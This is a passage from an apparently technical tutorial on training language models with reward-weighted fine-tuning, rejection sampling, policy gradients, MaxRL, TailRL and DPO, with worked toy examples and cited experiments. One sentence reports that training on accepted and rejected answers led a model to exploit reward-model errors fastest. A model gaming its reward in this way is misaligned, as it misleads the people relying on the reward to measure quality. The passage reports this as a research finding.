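Weighted likelihood must give decent probability to both kinds of matching letter. A model that chooses the opening and closing independently can do that only by mixing the two styles, so half its letters are mismatched and training has achieved nothing. Reinforcement learning gives up variety for quality, producing mostly one kind of matching letter and very few of the other. A second solution, in which almost every letter is friendly, is equally good. A transformer can easily make its closing depend on its opening, so this exact failure is unlikely, but the same trade-off between quality and variety could appear in less obvious ways on harder prompts. Norouzi and colleagues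 prove that the gap between the two objectives shrinks as the temperature rises.

These tendencies are usually called "mode covering" and "mode seeking", but the names can mislead. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that a mode-covering method can preserve less of what a model already knew than a mode-seeking one. SFT pulls probability away from the model's old behaviour to cover the new data, whereas reinforcement learning can make good outputs the model already produces more likely and leave the rest alone. Reward weighting on the reference model's own samples should fall somewhere in between, because its target only reweights what that model already wrote.

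The order used by SFT works clearly better when the model lacks the right behaviour. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, to match a teacher's probabilities, and varied only the order of the KL divergence. On questions about news the model had not learned, accuracy was 38% with the teacher first and 11% with the student first. On tool use, accuracy rose from 34% to 66% with the teacher first and to 56% with the student first. The experiment used no reward, but the explanation probably applies to reward weighting too. With the student first, the loss averages over the student's own outputs, which rarely include facts it hasn't learned.

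### Filtering by a fixed standard

The simplest weights are 1 for samples whose reward reaches a threshold and 0 for the rest. Researchers call this rejection sampling, or rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The general formula then gives the sampling distribution restricted to outputs that passed. With a threshold of 1, the model would write A1 and A2 each half the time and never write P or Q.

This largely answers both objections. Any acceptable output can be a target, and A1 and A2 stay equally likely even if one is slightly better, unlike in best of n. If every sample for a prompt is bad, all the weights are zero and the prompt causes no update. But the threshold must be in the right place. At 0.5, P also passes, and its probability rises from 40% to 67%, higher than under any weighting in the table.

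The hardest prompts disappear from the data because prompts without a passing sample are dropped. *LightReasoner* (2025) drew one solution per problem from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and kept those with the right final answer. This left about 4,000 problems for the weakest model and 7,000 for the strongest. The remaining prompts don't count equally. If training uses every passing sample, a prompt with a 90% pass rate supplies nine times as many targets as one with a 10% pass rate, although the model has less to learn from it.

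Developers can correct this imbalance by filtering or reweighting prompts. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that they commonly remove prompts that are too easy or too hard once, before training, and proposes filtering throughout training instead. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) multiplies the SFT update by one minus the model's current probability of success. A prompt the model solves 90% of the time gets a weight of 0.1, and one it solves 10% of the time gets 0.9. Giving hard prompts more weight works only because this method has a correct answer for every prompt, which filtering can't supply.

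### Why comparisons cannot set the threshold

A threshold needs rewards that are comparable across prompts, and preference comparisons don't provide them. As Lambert points out, only score differences affect the predicted preferences. Each comparison involves a single prompt, so $r(x,y)$ and $r(x,y) + c(x)$ fit the data equally well for any per-prompt constant $c(x)$.

Suppose the two letters to the landlord are both unusable, with true rewards of 0.2 and 0, and two thank-you notes are both fine, with true rewards of 1.0 and 0.8. The difference is 0.2 in each pair, so labellers' choices could look the same for both. A reward model might then score the better output 0.1 and the worse one −0.1 in each pair. Any threshold on these scores would keep a bad letter or discard a good note.

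Exponential weights don't depend on the constant, but they still always favour the better of two unusable letters. Subtracting the average reward for the prompt doesn't solve this problem either. In the four-letter example the average is 0.4, so P is above average even though it is bad.

Something else has to set the zero point for each prompt. For mathematics and code, an automatic check can do this. For letters, labellers could mark pairs in which neither output is acceptable, or compare each output with one already known to be just good enough. Ratings on a fixed scale would also work in principle, though Ziegler and colleagues' labellers used such a scale inconsistently. A reward model may partly learn absolute quality because it uses the same network for all prompts, but its training loss doesn't guarantee this. Errors in the reward would remain even if the zero point were right.

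### The cost of uneven weights

Sharper weights give a better target but leave fewer samples to learn it from. The usual measure is the *effective sample size*, which *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) defines for weights $w_1, \dots, w_B$ as

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals $B$ when all the weights are the same and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. For ten letters in the reference model's proportions (one A1, one A2, four P and four Q), it is 9.3 with weights $r + 1$, 5.3 with raw rewards and 3.3 with $\exp(r/0.25)$. With a threshold of 1, it is 2, because only two letters pass. On a prompt with a 1% pass rate, a developer would need about 1,000 samples to keep ten.

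With many samples, the effective share of the data is at most $e^{-\mathrm{KL}(p^* \| \mu)}$, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target $p^*$ and the sampling distribution $\mu$. At a divergence of 5, fewer than one sample in 148 effectively counts. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) gives an example from evaluation. It reweights stored answers to GSM8K problems to estimate how well best-of-n selection would do. As $n$ rises from 1 to 256, the effective sample size falls from 3,973 prompts to about 25. Weights this uneven would cause the same difficulty in a training loss.

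Capping the weights, as Peng and colleagues do, recovers some of the lost samples but changes the target. In the four-letter example, a cap of 20 raises the effective sample size from 3.3 to 5.3, but P goes from 21% back up to its pre-training 40%. With a cap, adding a constant to every reward also matters again, because a positive constant pushes more weights over the limit.

### How it compares with reinforcement learning

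*Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) compared three ways to train models to reason in several languages. SFT on correct solutions from another source reached an average accuracy of 46.3%. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning reached 66.8%, and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt, reached 71.5%.

The filtered solutions came from the model that had already been through reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore shows that a model can achieve four fifths of the gain from reinforcement learning by imitating that model's correct solutions. It does not show that filtering could achieve this gain without reinforcement learning. The paper attributes the remaining 4.7 points to fresh sampling during training and to the use of wrong answers as well as right ones.

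Some developers alternate between the two methods for this reason. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a model that interprets images and acts in physical settings. Its developers first trained it by reinforcement learning, then sampled four solutions per question from it. They filtered the solutions, partly by having a language model critique the reasoning, and kept about a million examples. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the pre-trained model on these examples and used it to start a second stage of reinforcement learning. They regard reinforcement learning as good at improving reasoning but expensive to scale.

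The weights given to passing samples still matter. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on filtered solutions and averaged accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. A method that weights samples by comparison with a separate reference model scored 31.9%. Their own method, which weights each token by the probability the model currently gives it, scored 35.4%. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* also reports large gains from using the full reward of a conversation instead of only selecting the best conversations. In both cases, the developers of the winning method made the comparison, and neither comparison shows that better weights can replace fresh samples.

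## Scoring the model's own samples

Reinforcement learning draws new samples from the current model for each update, so an output that looked good next to poor samples can lose its advantage as the model improves. The same can happen in repeated rounds of training on preferred samples.

### The policy gradient

For one prompt, the average reward is $J = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)$. The rewards don't depend on the model's parameters, so only the probabilities contribute to the gradient:

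$$\nabla J = \sum_y r(y)\,\nabla \pi(y) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\big].$$

The second step uses the identity $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$. Nobody can sum over all possible texts, but the last expression is an average over the model's own samples, so a few samples give an unbiased estimate. Williams published this method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. Each sample contributes its SFT gradient multiplied by its reward. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) remark that most reinforcement learning for language models looks like supervised learning on the model's own outputs.

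Subtracting a constant $b$ from every reward leaves this gradient unchanged on average, because the probabilities always sum to one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[b\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\big] = b \sum_y \nabla \pi(y) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

The constant is called a baseline, and it may differ from prompt to prompt. It reduces noise in the updates. Suppose every letter the model could write has reward 1, so there is nothing to learn. Without a baseline, each update still raises the probability of whichever letters the model sampled, and the model drifts at random. A baseline of 1 makes every update zero.

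The usual baseline is the average reward of several samples for the same prompt. GRPO subtracts this average from each sample's reward and then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. RLOO, a simpler method, subtracts the average reward of the other samples. Including a sample's own reward in its baseline only multiplies the average gradient by $(N-1)/N$ for $N$ samples.

The proof fails on fixed data. If the samples come from another distribution $\mu$, then $\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\nabla \log \pi]$ is the SFT gradient on the whole dataset, including the bad samples, and it is generally not zero. Lowering the baseline by $\delta$ adds $\delta$ times that gradient. The choice of baseline therefore affects what the model learns, just as adding 1 to every reward changed the result of reward-weighted likelihood. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) analyses a method that deliberately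 lowers the baseline to keep the model close to the data.

### How the mediocre letter rises and falls

In the example of the four letters to the landlord, the average reward starts at 0.4. As the model improves, the advantages change:

| | A1 and A2 (reward 1) | P (reward 0.5) | Q (reward 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage at average reward 0.4 | +0.6 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| Advantage at average reward 0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
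| Advantage at average reward 0.8 | +0.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |

At first P's reward is slightly above average, so training raises P along with the acceptable letters. Once the average reward passes 0.5, P's advantage is negative and training pushes P down. With gradient steps of size 1 on the four logits, P climbs from 40% to about 48% in five steps and then falls. It peaks when the average reward is about 0.54, a little after the sign change, because Q is still losing probability faster than P is.

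With a fixed dataset and a fixed baseline of 0.4, P would keep its advantage of +0.1 however good the model became. Fresh sampling is therefore a real answer to the objection about bad targets, provided that the model can already write something better than P. (A KL penalty would stop the process early, at the KL-regularised optimum.)

Scoring the model's own samples answers the objection about acceptable alternatives less well. A1 and A2 have the same advantage throughout, so they stay equally likely on average. But a model that writes only A1 has the same expected reward as one that writes both, so the objective does not restore A2 if it becomes rare by chance.

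### What negative weights add

Subtracting the average gives some samples a negative weight, which none of the reward-weighted likelihoods did. When rewards are 0 or 1 and the pass rate is $p$, a success has weight $1-p$ and a failure has weight $-p$ (*Don't Let Gains FADE*, 2026). At a pass rate of 10%, each success has weight +0.9 and each failure −0.1. Among 100 samples, the ten successes total +9 and the 90 failures total −9. The two totals cancel at every pass rate.

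A negative weight lets training make a bad sample less likely without choosing a target to replace it. In the three-token example, suppose the model samples the wrong token W, which has probability 0.10, and the weight is −1. The SFT gradient changes sign, so a step of size 1 lowers W's logit by 0.90 and raises those of A and B by 0.45 each. The new probabilities are 0.486 for A, 0.486 for B and 0.028 for W. The chance of an acceptable token rises from 90% to 97%, and A and B share the gain equally. The SFT step on A raised that chance to 92% and cut B from 0.45 to 0.25.

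This works well because everything other than W was good. In the four-letter example, a step of size 1 that penalises Q raises the probability of P from 40% to 58%, but raises the combined probability of the two acceptable letters only from 20% to 21%. The freed probability goes mainly to outputs that were already likely, whether or not they are good. If sampling continues, the model writes P more often, and training can then penalise P when it scores below average.

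### Why negative weights are unstable on fixed data

Training on fixed data keeps pushing down a negatively weighted output even after the model has almost stopped producing it. If the letter Q makes up 40% of the dataset and has weight −1, those samples push its logit down by $0.4 \times (1 - \pi(Q))$ per step of size 1. As $\pi(Q)$ approaches zero, the push approaches 0.4. With on-policy sampling, the factor of 0.4 becomes $\pi(Q)$, so the push also approaches zero. A log-probability has no lower bound, so on fixed data the push can continue indefinitely. Because a real network's outputs share weights, this eventually damages other logits.

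Le Roux and colleagues say the bad-sample part of this objective pushes the model to be as far from the bad samples as possible. Early stopping, a baseline or a KL penalty can limit the damage, but the researchers argue that each does so by partly or completely ignoring the bad samples.

Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, give separate terms to accepted and rejected samples:

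$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{accepted}}[\log \pi] - (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{rejected}}[\log \pi] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi).$$

It is easy to work out how strong the KL penalty must be. Take $\alpha = 0$, so that training uses only rejected samples. Average over all the reference model's samples, with accepted ones contributing zero, and let $b(y)$ be 1 for a rejected output and 0 for an accepted one. Up to a constant, the objective is

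$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\big[\beta - b(y)\big]\log \pi(y).$$

At $\beta = 1$, rejected outputs have zero weight and the optimum is the reference model restricted to accepted outputs, as with filtering by a fixed standard. At $\beta = 2$, accepted outputs count twice as much as rejected ones, so a model that writes acceptable letters 20% of the time would reach 33%. Below 1, rejected outputs have negative weight and the objective has no maximum. This matches experiments on simulated control tasks, where learning from rejected samples alone needed a $\beta$ above 1, while learning from accepted samples alone worked at any setting tested.

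Rejected samples help even if the best possible result is the same as filtering, because the KL term needs no labels and can preserve good behaviour that nobody has marked as good. Abdolmaleki and colleagues showed this on a robot-stacking task with 140,000 recorded episodes, using accept and reject labels only from the first 40,000. Imitating all the episodes gave an average reward of 24, and imitating only the accepted samples gave 27. Imitating everything while pushing down the rejected samples gave 77, and using all three terms gave 93. They built the dataset to make this effect strong, and acknowledge that it may be smaller in more natural settings.

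They also trained Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, on four answers per prompt. A reward model ranked the answers, and training accepted the top two and rejected the bottom two. Training on both accepted and rejected answers was faster than training on either alone. It also led the model to exploit errors in the reward model fastest, and GPT-4's preference for the trained model's answers dropped partway through training. Because the labels are relative, training would still accept two answers to a prompt even if all four were bad.

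### Fresh samples and negative weights compared

Reinforcement learning usually combines fresh samples with negative weights, which makes it hard to tell which one helps. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) separated the two by comparing methods with neither feature, such as fine-tuning on the preferred sample, with methods that had one or both. These early experiments are now mostly of historical interest because the models were small.

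Some tasks based the reward only on an answer's length, which controlled how far the best answers lay from what the model usually wrote. When the reward favoured very short answers, which the model rarely produced, fresh samples and negative weights each helped a good deal, and combining them worked best. DPO, which also uses the rejected answers, did much better there than training on the preferred ones alone. When the reward favoured answers of typical length, all the methods performed about the same. Training only on preferred samples can therefore be enough if the model already writes good outputs often.

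On more realistic preference data, with Pythia-1.4B and Mistral-7B, DPO again raised the score from a separate reward model by much more than training only on the preferred answers did. Training only on the preferred answers also made the rejected answers more likely, presumably because the two answers to each prompt were similar. With Pythia, DPO lowered the probability of both answers, and the freed probability went to answers outside the dataset, which could be better or worse. With Mistral, whose training pairs came from models of different ability and so differed more in content, DPO made the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

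### Training on only the failures or only the successes

Mathematics problems allow a cleaner test, because a program can check the final answer. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained models on 7,500 problems, with eight fresh solutions per problem. One version learned only from correct solutions and another only from incorrect ones. The researchers measured pass@$k$, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts is correct.

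For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, learning only from correct solutions raised pass@1, but the model scored below the untrained model for $k$ above 8 because it had concentrated on the solutions it sampled early. Learning only from incorrect solutions improved on the untrained model up to $k = 256$, and pass@1 was comparable to that of standard reinforcement learning. On the MATH test set, Qwen3-4B trained only on failures reached 94.0% at one attempt and 98.0% at 64, while GRPO reached 93.9% and 98.2%. Zhu and colleagues' explanation is that, as in the three-token example, making a wrong step less likely moves probability to alternatives that were already likely under the model.

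That explanation also implies that the method needs a model that can already produce good alternatives. Qwen3-4B clearly could, since it scored 94.5% before this training with its built-in longer reasoning mode turned on. The experiment trained the model with that mode turned off.

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models and found that training on either kind of sample alone generally did worse than training on both. For Qwen2.5-7B-Math, failures alone only matched the standard method at 32 attempts. A version of Qwen already trained to imitate another reasoning model got worse with either kind alone. Qwen3-8B-Base learned to guess answers without reasoning when trained only on successes. When trained only on failures, its reward fluctuated without steady progress and it eventually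 produced garbled characters, because probability kept moving from likely tokens to irrelevant ones. In tests of different weight ratios, performance on held-out problems was best when positive weights were half the negative ones.

Tang and colleagues' results are the better guide to what a developer should expect because they cover more kinds of model. But when the checker is weak, failures may still be more reliable than successes, since a program that fails a unit test is wrong, while one that passes a few tests may also be wrong. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, therefore lower the probability of only those outputs that a check has proved wrong and treat the rest as unlabelled. This avoids training on bad outputs that passed the check. They report higher pass@$k$ than other methods on code, logic and mathematics when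 no reliable checker is available.

### The likelihood of any correct answer

A checker that marks outputs as right or wrong also makes it possible to write a likelihood with no preferred sample in it. SFT maximises $\log \pi(y_w)$, the log-probability of one output. If $C$ is the set of all correct outputs for a prompt, one can instead maximise

$$\log p, \qquad p = \sum_{y \in C} \pi(y),$$

where $p$ is the pass rate. In the three-token example, $C$ contains A and B, so $p = 0.9$. The gradient with respect to a correct token's logit is $\pi_v/p - \pi_v$, and with respect to a wrong token's logit it is $-\pi_v$. That gives $0.45/0.9 - 0.45 = +0.05$ for both A and B, and −0.10 for W. Both acceptable tokens rise equally. These are the same steps that SFT took on average when half its targets were A and half were B, but here no one had to collect a balanced dataset.

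The objective does not balance A and B, though. If the model gives A 0.6, B 0.3 and W 0.1, the steps are +0.067, +0.033 and −0.1. A stays about twice as likely as B, whereas SFT on balanced targets would have moved them toward equal probability. For most purposes this is fine, since a user who would accept either answer has no reason to want them equally often.

The gradient of $\log p$ has a simple form:

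$$\nabla \log p = \frac{\sum_{y \in C} \pi(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)}{p} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y) \,\big|\, y \text{ is correct}\big].$$

One can maximise the likelihood of the whole correct set by sampling from the model, keeping the correct outputs and taking an SFT step on their average. This avoids the need for a list of the correct answers, which was the obstacle for the learners in Joshi and colleagues' theory. A single step still depends on which correct outputs the model samples. If it samples only A, the step lowers B's probability, just as SFT on A does. The method treats A and B equally only on average over many samples.

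Maximising the expected reward instead gives $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$. For one prompt, this points in the same direction as the gradient of the log-likelihood but is scaled by $p$. When a model learns many prompts at once, the choice between the two objectives determines how much each prompt counts.

### Maximum likelihood reinforcement learning

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a training method, MaxRL, on this likelihood. It starts from the series

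$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

For $p = 0.1$, the terms are −0.9, −0.405, −0.243 and so on, and they add up to −2.303. The quantity $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ attempts all fail, or one minus pass@$k$. Differentiating therefore gives

$$\nabla \log p = \nabla\,\text{pass@}1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\nabla\,\text{pass@}2 + \tfrac{1}{3}\nabla\,\text{pass@}3 + \cdots$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. The later terms matter most on hard prompts, where a single attempt usually fails but one of many might succeed.

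MaxRL needs only a small change to REINFORCE. Both methods draw $N$ samples for a prompt, of which $K$ are correct, and add up the gradients of the correct samples. REINFORCE divides this sum by $N$, while MaxRL divides it by $K$ and skips the prompt if $K = 0$. With 16 samples and one success, MaxRL gives that success a weight of 1 instead of 1/16. With eight successes, each gets 1/8.

To see what this estimates, suppose at least one sample is correct. The correct samples are then draws from the model's correct outputs, so the average of their gradients is $\nabla \log p$ in expectation. The chance of having at least one is $1-(1-p)^N$, so the expected update is

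$$\big[1-(1-p)^N\big]\,\nabla \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{1}{k}\nabla\,\text{pass@}k.$$

This is the series cut off after $N$ terms. With one sample it is ordinary reinforcement learning, and with more samples it approaches the full likelihood. In REINFORCE, extra samples only make the estimate less noisy, but in MaxRL they also change the objective. (The practical version subtracts a baseline as well, so it also pushes failures down. Because it drops the baseline when every sample fails, it corresponds to $N-1$ terms.)

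The difference between the methods is easiest to see if we write every update as a weight times $\nabla p$:

| Pass rate | Expected reward | GRPO | MaxRL with 16 samples | Full log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 1 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Hard prompts need the extra weight because $\nabla p$ is tiny for them. If a prompt has one correct output, the derivative of the pass rate with respect to that output's logit is $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.01 at a pass rate of 1% and 0.25 at 50%. The gradient in ordinary reinforcement learning is therefore about 25 times as large for the prompt with the 50% pass rate. Under the full log-likelihood, the gradient is $1-p$, which is 0.99 at 1% and 0.5 at 50%. GRPO also gives hard prompts some extra weight, but it gives just as much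 to prompts the model almost always solves.

### How MaxRL compares with GRPO

The largest experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on about 50,000 mathematics problems for 1,000 steps, with 16 samples per problem. On four benchmarks, including AIME 2025 and MATH-500, MaxRL's pass@1 was similar to or higher than GRPO's. MaxRL's advantage was clearer over repeated attempts. GRPO's pass@$k$ deteriorated at large $k$, while MaxRL's was higher than both GRPO's and the untrained model's in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark. MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to reach the same pass@$k$. Users benefit from this reduction only if they have a perfect checker to pick out the correct attempt, as in formal proofs and some programming tasks.

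MaxRL also had an advantage in smaller experiments. In one, a transformer with about 3 million parameters learned to find paths through a million different mazes. MaxRL with four samples per maze beat RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 beat GRPO with 128. On GSM8K, with a 360-million-parameter model and up to 50 passes through the same problems, RLOO and GRPO reached their best pass@1 after about ten passes. MaxRL improved more slowly at first but overtook them after about 30 passes and ended higher. Its pass@$k$ also held up much better. In an image-classification test where the exact likelihood was available for comparison, MaxRL came close to ordinary supervised training given enough samples, while REINFORCE barely improved from its low starting accuracy.

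MaxRL's developers ran all these comparisons, using models with at most 4 billion parameters. But the results are consistent across very different tasks, so they are unlikely to come from lucky tuning on one benchmark. They are evidence that MaxRL divides effort better among prompts. They are weaker evidence about variety among the correct answers to a single prompt, because solving more of the hard prompts raises pass@$k$ even if the model finds only one solution to each.

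### Which function of the pass rate to maximise

A few months before MaxRL appeared, Davis and Recht showed that many training methods with right-or-wrong rewards maximise some increasing function $h(p)$ of the pass rate, averaged over prompts. The weight on $\nabla p$ is then the derivative $h'(p)$. REINFORCE has $h(p) = p$. Fine-tuning on fresh correct samples, averaged over the successes, has approximately $h(p) = \log p$. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. Dividing by the variance instead would give approximately the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

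These functions can rank models differently. Suppose a model has a 1% pass rate on one prompt and 50% on another, and we could raise either the first to 2% or the second to 60%.

| Objective | Gain from 1% to 2% | Gain from 50% to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ (REINFORCE) | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ (GRPO) | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| $\log p$ (MaxRL with many samples) | 0.69 | 0.18 |

Only the logarithm favours the hard prompt here, even though a user who gets one answer per prompt would clearly prefer the other improvement.

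Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to $p$ itself. They point out that all of them have the same optimum if a model is flexible enough to answer every prompt correctly. That is true, but training stops long before a model reaches the optimum, and they acknowledge that the choice of function may affect the path training takes. The MaxRL experiments suggest that it affects the path a good deal. Davis and Recht also doubt that $\log p$ should be called maximum likelihood when a prompt has several correct answers, because no single observed answer corresponds to it. This objection is mostly about naming, and the gradient treats A and B equally whatever the objective is called.

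Still, the logarithm may not be the best choice. Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, considers weights of the form $p^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma = 0$ is ordinary reinforcement learning and $\gamma = 1$ is the log-likelihood. With 16 samples and $\gamma = 2$, a group with one success gets an update 8.5 times as strong as in MaxRL, and a group with eight successes gets one 1.9 times as strong. The strongest updates then depend on a single sample and are very noisy. Zheng argues that the best $\gamma$ depends on this noise, on how readily each prompt's pass rate responds to training, and on whether the goal is to succeed in a single attempt or at least once in many. The argument is mathematical, and its illustrative curves come from a stylised example.

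### Limited samples and graded rewards

With a limited number of samples, MaxRL falls short of the full likelihood mainly on hard prompts. For a prompt with pass rate $p$ and $N$ samples, the factor $1-(1-p)^N$ is almost 1 when the pass rate is 50% and there are 16 samples, but only 0.15 when the pass rate is 1%. Raising it to 0.5 at that pass rate would take 69 samples. In *SERA*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2026) keep the total number of samples fixed and give more of them to hard prompts, so that these factors become roughly equal. They report better pass@$k$ than MaxRL on mazes and mathematics with the same number of samples.

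Letters don't come with a right-or-wrong checker, and a reward between 0 and 1 may describe them better. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, extend MaxRL to such rewards with a method called TailRL. Every threshold $\tau$ turns a graded reward into a pass-or-fail test, and TailRL maximises the average log-probability of passing:

$$J_{\text{TailRL}} = \int_0^1 \log \Pr\big(r(y) > \tau\big)\,d\tau.$$

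The samples above each threshold share one unit of credit equally. Take ten letters in the model's initial proportions: one A1, one A2, four P and four Q. A1, A2 and the four P pass every threshold below 0.5, so each of these six gets $0.5/6 = 0.083$. Only A1 and A2 pass the thresholds from 0.5 to 1, so each gets another 0.25. The weights are therefore 0.333 for A1 and A2, 0.083 for each P and 0 for each Q, with an average of 0.1. This puts P below average from the start, whereas its ordinary advantage was +0.1. The first update's target gives A1, A2 and P a third of the probability each, so P falls from 40% instead of rising.

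This depends on the size of the reward. If P had a reward of 0.9, the same calculation would give it 60% of the target. TailRL therefore needs rewards whose sizes are meaningful, which pairwise comparisons don't provide.

Ramasubramanian and colleagues tested TailRL on making programs run faster and report a 7.7-fold speedup for the best of 1,024 programs. Models trained with GRPO and RLOO ended up copying the original program. Copying is a safe, mediocre answer, like P, and a model that settles on it stops producing the rare better answers it would need to learn from.

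### Prompts with no successful sample

None of these weightings helps if every sample for a prompt fails. MaxRL then has no gradient to average. In GRPO, every reward equals the group average, so every advantage is zero. With 16 samples, all of them fail 85% of the time at a pass rate of 1% and 98% of the time at 0.1%. At the lower rate, a 50% chance of at least one success would take about 690 samples. Davis and Recht conclude that if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer, no refinement of the policy gradient will help.

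Progress on other prompts can help indirectly, because all prompts share the same weights. During training, MaxRL found at least one correct solution for a larger share of problems than GRPO did. A developer can also supply demonstrations. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that MaxRL's update is an ordinary likelihood step on correct samples, so the same loss can be used on a mixture of demonstrations and the model's own correct samples. In controlled tests on reasoning puzzles with a 124-million-parameter model, mixing the two kinds of data gave higher accuracy than training on them in separate stages with the same amount of compute.

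When every sample is wrong, training on failures alone still produces an update, but if the model can't solve the prompt, the probability taken from those samples likely moves to another wrong answer. Graded rewards also produce an update, since failed attempts can have different scores. If the model writes only P and Q, each half the time, the average reward is 0.25 and P's advantage is +0.25, so training leads to a model that invents the date of the boiler's failure in every letter.

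## Learning from the difference between two bad samples

Suppose a labeller sees only the two bad letters to the landlord, P with the invented date and Q with the threat. Fine-tuning on P teaches the model to invent dates. But if the labeller prefers P to Q, the model can also learn from the difference between them, and may then be able to write something better than either. Any objective that lowers the probability of Q can use this difference. Researchers have studied this mostly with Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimization (DPO).

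### The DPO loss

DPO starts from the policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty, $\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)/Z$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z.$$

The last term is the same for every output to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two of them. Rafailov and colleagues therefore treat the model in training as the best policy for some reward, and call that reward implicit:

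$$\hat r_\theta(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

It is positive for an output that training has made more likely and negative for one that training has made less likely. Write $y_w$ for the preferred sample and $y_l$ for the rejected one. The two-option version of the rule that Ziegler and colleagues fitted to their labellers' choices gives the probability that $y_w$ wins as $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(y_w) - \hat r_\theta(y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of this probability:

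$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(y_w) - \hat r_\theta(y_l)\big)\big].$$

Its gradient is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(y_l) - \hat r_\theta(y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The bracket on the right contains an SFT step towards the preferred sample and a reversed SFT step away from the rejected one. The factor in front is large when the rejected sample has the higher implicit reward. Before training, both implicit rewards are zero and the factor is 0.5. The factor is 0.88 if the rejected sample's implicit reward is 2 higher than the preferred sample's, and 0.12 if it is 2 lower. When Rafailov and colleagues left this factor out, the model could degenerate and produce useless text.

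Training separates the two samples further when the labels are more consistent. If labellers prefer $y_w$ 80% of the time, the loss is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by $\log 4$, or 1.39. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of $y_w$ against $y_l$ have then grown by a factor of $4^{10}$, about a million. If every label favours $y_w$, widening the gap between the rewards always lowers the loss.

### How a comparison can lead past both samples

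If the model had a separate logit for every letter, DPO would not make the acceptable letters more likely. The gradient would raise P's logit, lower Q's by the same amount and leave the logits of the two acceptable letters unchanged. Starting from the usual probabilities (10% each for A1 and A2, 40% each for P and Q), raising P's logit by 1 and lowering Q's by 1 increases P's probability to 76% and reduces the combined probability of the acceptable letters from 20% to 14%.

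A real network shares its weights among all letters, so a change that separates P from Q also affects other letters. As an extreme case, suppose training can change only one number, $s$, which sets how strongly the model favours quality. Let A1 and A2 have quality 2, P quality 1 and Q quality 0, and let each letter's logit be its reference log-probability plus $s$ times its quality. The gradient of P's log-probability with respect to $s$ is P's quality minus the average quality of what the model writes. SFT on P therefore raises $s$ only until the average quality equals P's. In DPO the average cancels, leaving P's quality minus Q's, which is always 1.

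| Training | A1 and A2 together | P | Q | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None ($s = 0$) | 20.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 0.80 |
| SFT on P, to convergence | 29.3% | 41.4% | 29.3% | 1.00 |
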